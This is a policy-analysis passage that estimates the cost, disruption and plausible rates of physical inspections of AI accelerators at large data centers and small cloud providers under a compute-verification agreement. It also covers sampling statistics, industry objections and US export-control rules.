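One designer of AI monitoring systems expects acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These limits were for monitoring equipment, but inspections would presumably have to fit within the same budget.

If each accelerator costs $50,000, including a share of the rack, the site's hardware would cost $5 billion, or $1 billion a year over five years. The 1% limit would then allow $10 million a year for verification, and the 10% limit would allow $100 million.

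| Inspections in one year | Estimated cost | Share of yearly hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 230 trays, boards only, during existing restarts | $1.3 million | 0.1% |
| 230 trays, boards only, one stop per tray | $42 million | 4% |
| 22 accelerators opened, one twentieth of the transistor layer examined | $5.7 million | 0.6% |
| 22 accelerators opened, whole layer examined | $26 million | 2.6% |
| 230 accelerators opened, whole layer examined | $277 million | 28% |

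These estimates value lost computing time at the rental rate of $10.85 per GPU-hour and staff time at $100 an hour. They include $200,000 for every tray that is damaged or goes to the laboratory for destructive examination, but exclude the inspectors' pay and travel. The rental rate probably overstates the loss, and this affects the second row most.

Opening 22 accelerators would fit under the 1% limit if the laboratory examined a twentieth of each transistor layer, but not if it examined whole layers, mainly because of the laboratory's bill. Opening 230 accelerators and examining whole layers would exceed even the 10% limit, which makes it unsuitable as a routine inspection.

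### Baker's worldwide estimate

Baker made a rough estimate in 2023 of what chip inspections would cost the world economy. Inspectors would examine enough chips to have a 90% chance of detecting a violation involving 10,000 chips running for a year. They would need to examine about 0.023% of all the chips covered, for any total well above 10,000.

Baker then assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. Multiplying 0.023% by 100 and dividing by 365 gives a loss of about 0.006% of the chips' yearly output. To be cautious, Baker treated AI chips as if they produced the entire gross world product, so the inspections would cost 0.006% of it. A similar calculation for nuclear energy, which Baker put at 0.4% of gross world product, gave 0.002% for IAEA inspections. Baker warns that these approximations are extremely rough.

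The assumption about 100 chips amounts to 2,400 GPU-hours per examined chip. Today's machines could lose much less or much more.

| What stops | GPU-hours lost | Compared with Baker's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One tray of four accelerators for 80 minutes | 5 | 450 times less |
| A rack of 72 for four hours | 288 | 8 times less |
| A rack of 72 for a day | 1,728 | 28% less |
| A Huawei CloudMatrix with 384 accelerators for a day | 9,216 | 4 times more |
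| A training job on 100,000 accelerators for 10 minutes | 16,700 | 7 times more |

Baker's assumption is thus cautious if the technician works during an existing restart and stops only one rack, but too optimistic if each examination stops a very large training job. Even then, the loss would be about 0.04% of the chips' yearly output, because Baker's inspectors examine so few chips.

At a site with 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would examine 23 a year, a tenth of the sample in the budget above. The number is smaller because they would draw one sample across all the sites covered by an agreement. If there were 100 such sites, with 10 million accelerators in total, 10,000 altered chips would make up 0.1% of them. A joint sample of 2,302 would have a 90% chance of including at least one altered chip, and each site would lose an average of 23 trays.

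Operators would welcome a joint sample, but it is less likely to catch a small violation at one site. If one operator altered 1,000 chips and nobody else cheated, the sample would have about a 21% chance of including any of them. An agreement could use the joint sample for routine checks and examine 230 chips at any site that inspectors had reason to suspect.

Baker also compared the IAEA's inspections, about 2,900 a year, with the number of large data centers, which was estimated at the time to be between 100 and 1,000. An inspectorate of similar capacity could have visited each of 1,000 sites almost three times a year.

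### A small cloud provider

Suppose a small cloud company has 2,000 accelerators on 500 trays in 28 racks, with ten spare trays. One customer uses the whole cluster for a training job. If an unannounced removal stops the job for 2.9 hours, as it might have on Lablup's cluster, the company loses 5,800 GPU-hours. That is 0.033% of its yearly capacity, about 17 times the share a large site loses in a 10-minute stop.

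However, this provider doesn't always need as many inspections. If a serious violation takes at least 1,000 altered chips, half of the provider's chips would have to be altered, and inspectors who examined four would have a 94% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Detecting smaller violations takes larger samples.

| Share of chips altered | Accelerators examined | Loss from unannounced stops | Loss with a saved checkpoint and a spare |
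|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 22 | 0.7% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 217 | 7.2% | 1.3% |

The last row is also impractical because a sample of 217 accelerators would fall on about 184 trays, more than a third of the site's total. With only ten spares, the provider would have to let inspectors take the trays in about 19 batches or wait while they examined each one.

The visits themselves also burden a small company more. If each visit takes 40 hours of paperwork and two escorts for two days, the provider spends 72 staff hours, not counting the work of opening trays. Monthly visits would then take up about 5% of a ten-person technical staff's working time, while a large operator would hardly notice them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that random return requests might be cheaper for chip owners because they wouldn't have to host and escort inspectors. The provider would still have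 to pack and ship whole trays.

If an agreement exempted small providers, a cheater could avoid inspection by spreading its chips among them. Sampling from the combined chips of many providers would prevent this without requiring a large sample from each. Inspectors would also need to learn whether the same owner or customer controlled chips at several providers.

### What operators can bear and what they will accept

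Data center operators have said little in public about how many physical inspections they could tolerate. The closest evidence comes from trade associations objecting to proposed reporting requirements. In 2024, BIS proposed that companies file quarterly reports on their advanced AI models and computing clusters. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked for reports once or twice a year instead, saying this would reduce the strain on resources. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for yearly reports and pointed to an official estimate that the requirements would take 5,000 hours of work.

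By comparison, examining 230 trays at one site with the cooling plates removed would take the operator about 3,700 hours. Associations have a reason to ask for lighter rules than their members could tolerate, and filing reports doesn't require stopping any machines. Still, companies that resist four reports a year would probably resist twelve visits, even if the lost computing time were negligible.

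Operators also compare their inspection burden with that of their competitors. A loss of 0.44% would delay a 100-day training run by about half a day, and a loss of 5.3% by more than five days. Operators may accept such a delay if every competitor faces it, but not if a competitor in another country escapes inspection. Baker's study of nuclear agreements lists national competitiveness among the pressures on negotiators, along with secrecy, cost and disruption.

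The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. ITI, a technology trade association, argues in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government tracking mandate would push foreign customers toward other suppliers. The concern is that the chips would seem to be under US government control, so even a free and instant inspection might not satisfy those customers.

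A draft of a U.S. House bill mentions periodic on-site audits as one way to meet its requirements. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that companies rather than the government would have to prove where the chips are. Companies would therefore probably pay for much of the checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included a companion version in its annual defense bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

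Operators may accept more inspections if they get something in return. The House draft suggests that better security could allow larger and faster chip shipments. Penalties for refusing can have a similar effect. Under a rule that BIS (2026) announced in November, a foreign data center needs to give its chip supplier enough information about how it vets its customers. If it doesn't, the supplier counts as knowing that the sale needs a license, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A similar rule for physical inspections would make it harder for operators that refused them to get more chips.

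The same rule ended the Data Center Validated End User program, so operators can no longer use its half-yearly reports as a guide to how often to expect official checks.

Secrecy could keep inspection rates lowest at the most important sites. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give foreign inspectors less physical access to more sensitive facilities and rely more on technical monitoring there. That might persuade a government to sign, but altered chips would do the most harm at sites training the most advanced models. Operators of those sites should have to accept better seals or permanent monitoring in exchange for fewer visits.

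Who pays also affects how carefully each side works. If the operator bears all the losses, inspectors have little reason to wait for a restart, even though waiting could cut the yearly loss from $42 million to less than $1 million. If the inspectorate pays for every lost GPU-hour, the operator has less reason to keep a spare ready. A fixed payment per tray, based on the losses from a well-prepared removal, would encourage both sides to limit the disruption.

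### Plausible inspection rates

The rates below assume that ten inspectors examine trays at the large site for one or two working weeks a year, and that four inspectors make one two-day visit to the small provider. The rates describe alternative uses of that time, so a team that removes cooling plates will examine fewer boards. The large site could also host shorter visits for counting and seal checks.

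| Depth | Large site with 100,000 accelerators | Small provider with 2,000 | First limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and labels | 2 to 4 visits a year | 1 or 2 visits a year | Escorts and secrecy | Medium |
| Attestation | Every chip, at least monthly | Every chip, at least monthly | Trust in the software | Medium |
| Seals on tray fronts | Up to 2,300 per visit | All 500 trays | Inspectors' time | Medium |
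| Circuit boards | 110 to 220 trays a year | Up to 17 trays a year | Inspectors and technicians | Low |
| Chips under cooling plates | 40 to 75 trays a year | Up to 6 trays a year | Trained technicians, or spares if trays leave the site | Low |
| Destructive examination | Up to 18 chips partly, or about 1 completely | Only after suspicion | Laboratory capacity | Medium |

The confidence levels refer to whether an operator could bear the rate, not whether it would agree. Confidence is only medium for counting because, although officials already do it, they haven't published how much of the operator's time it takes. The rates for boards and cooling plates depend mostly on guessed working times. Ten sites share one laboratory for destructive examination, and it is more certain that the rate is low than that the exact number is right.

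Attestation is quick and cheap enough to cover every chip. If each check paused the whole training job for a minute, the large site would lose 0.002% of its computing time with monthly checks and 0.07% with daily ones. A system that also measures the chips' distance from trusted servers would need firmware costing less than $1 million to develop and a worldwide server network costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to an estimate cited by Avellar and Grunewald. Operators are more likely to object to installing the software than to the time the checks take.

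Inspectors can check far more trays if they examine seals instead of removing trays. At two minutes per seal, five pairs of inspectors could check 2,302 trays in about two working days without stopping any accelerators. That would give them a 90% chance of finding a broken seal if 0.1% of trays had one. Scher and Thiergart also think it is easy to verify that nobody has tampered with chips if the chips are already tamper-evident. An inspectorate that wanted to examine more hardware would therefore gain more from better seals than from persuading operators to give up more computing time.

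The first agreement could start well below these rates. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and suggests that AI verification also start with a limited system that governments can expand. During a first year with 20 or 30 tray removals, inspectors and operators could record the working time, lost GPU-hours and damage from each. They could then replace the guesses about boards and cooling plates with measurements before negotiating a higher rate.
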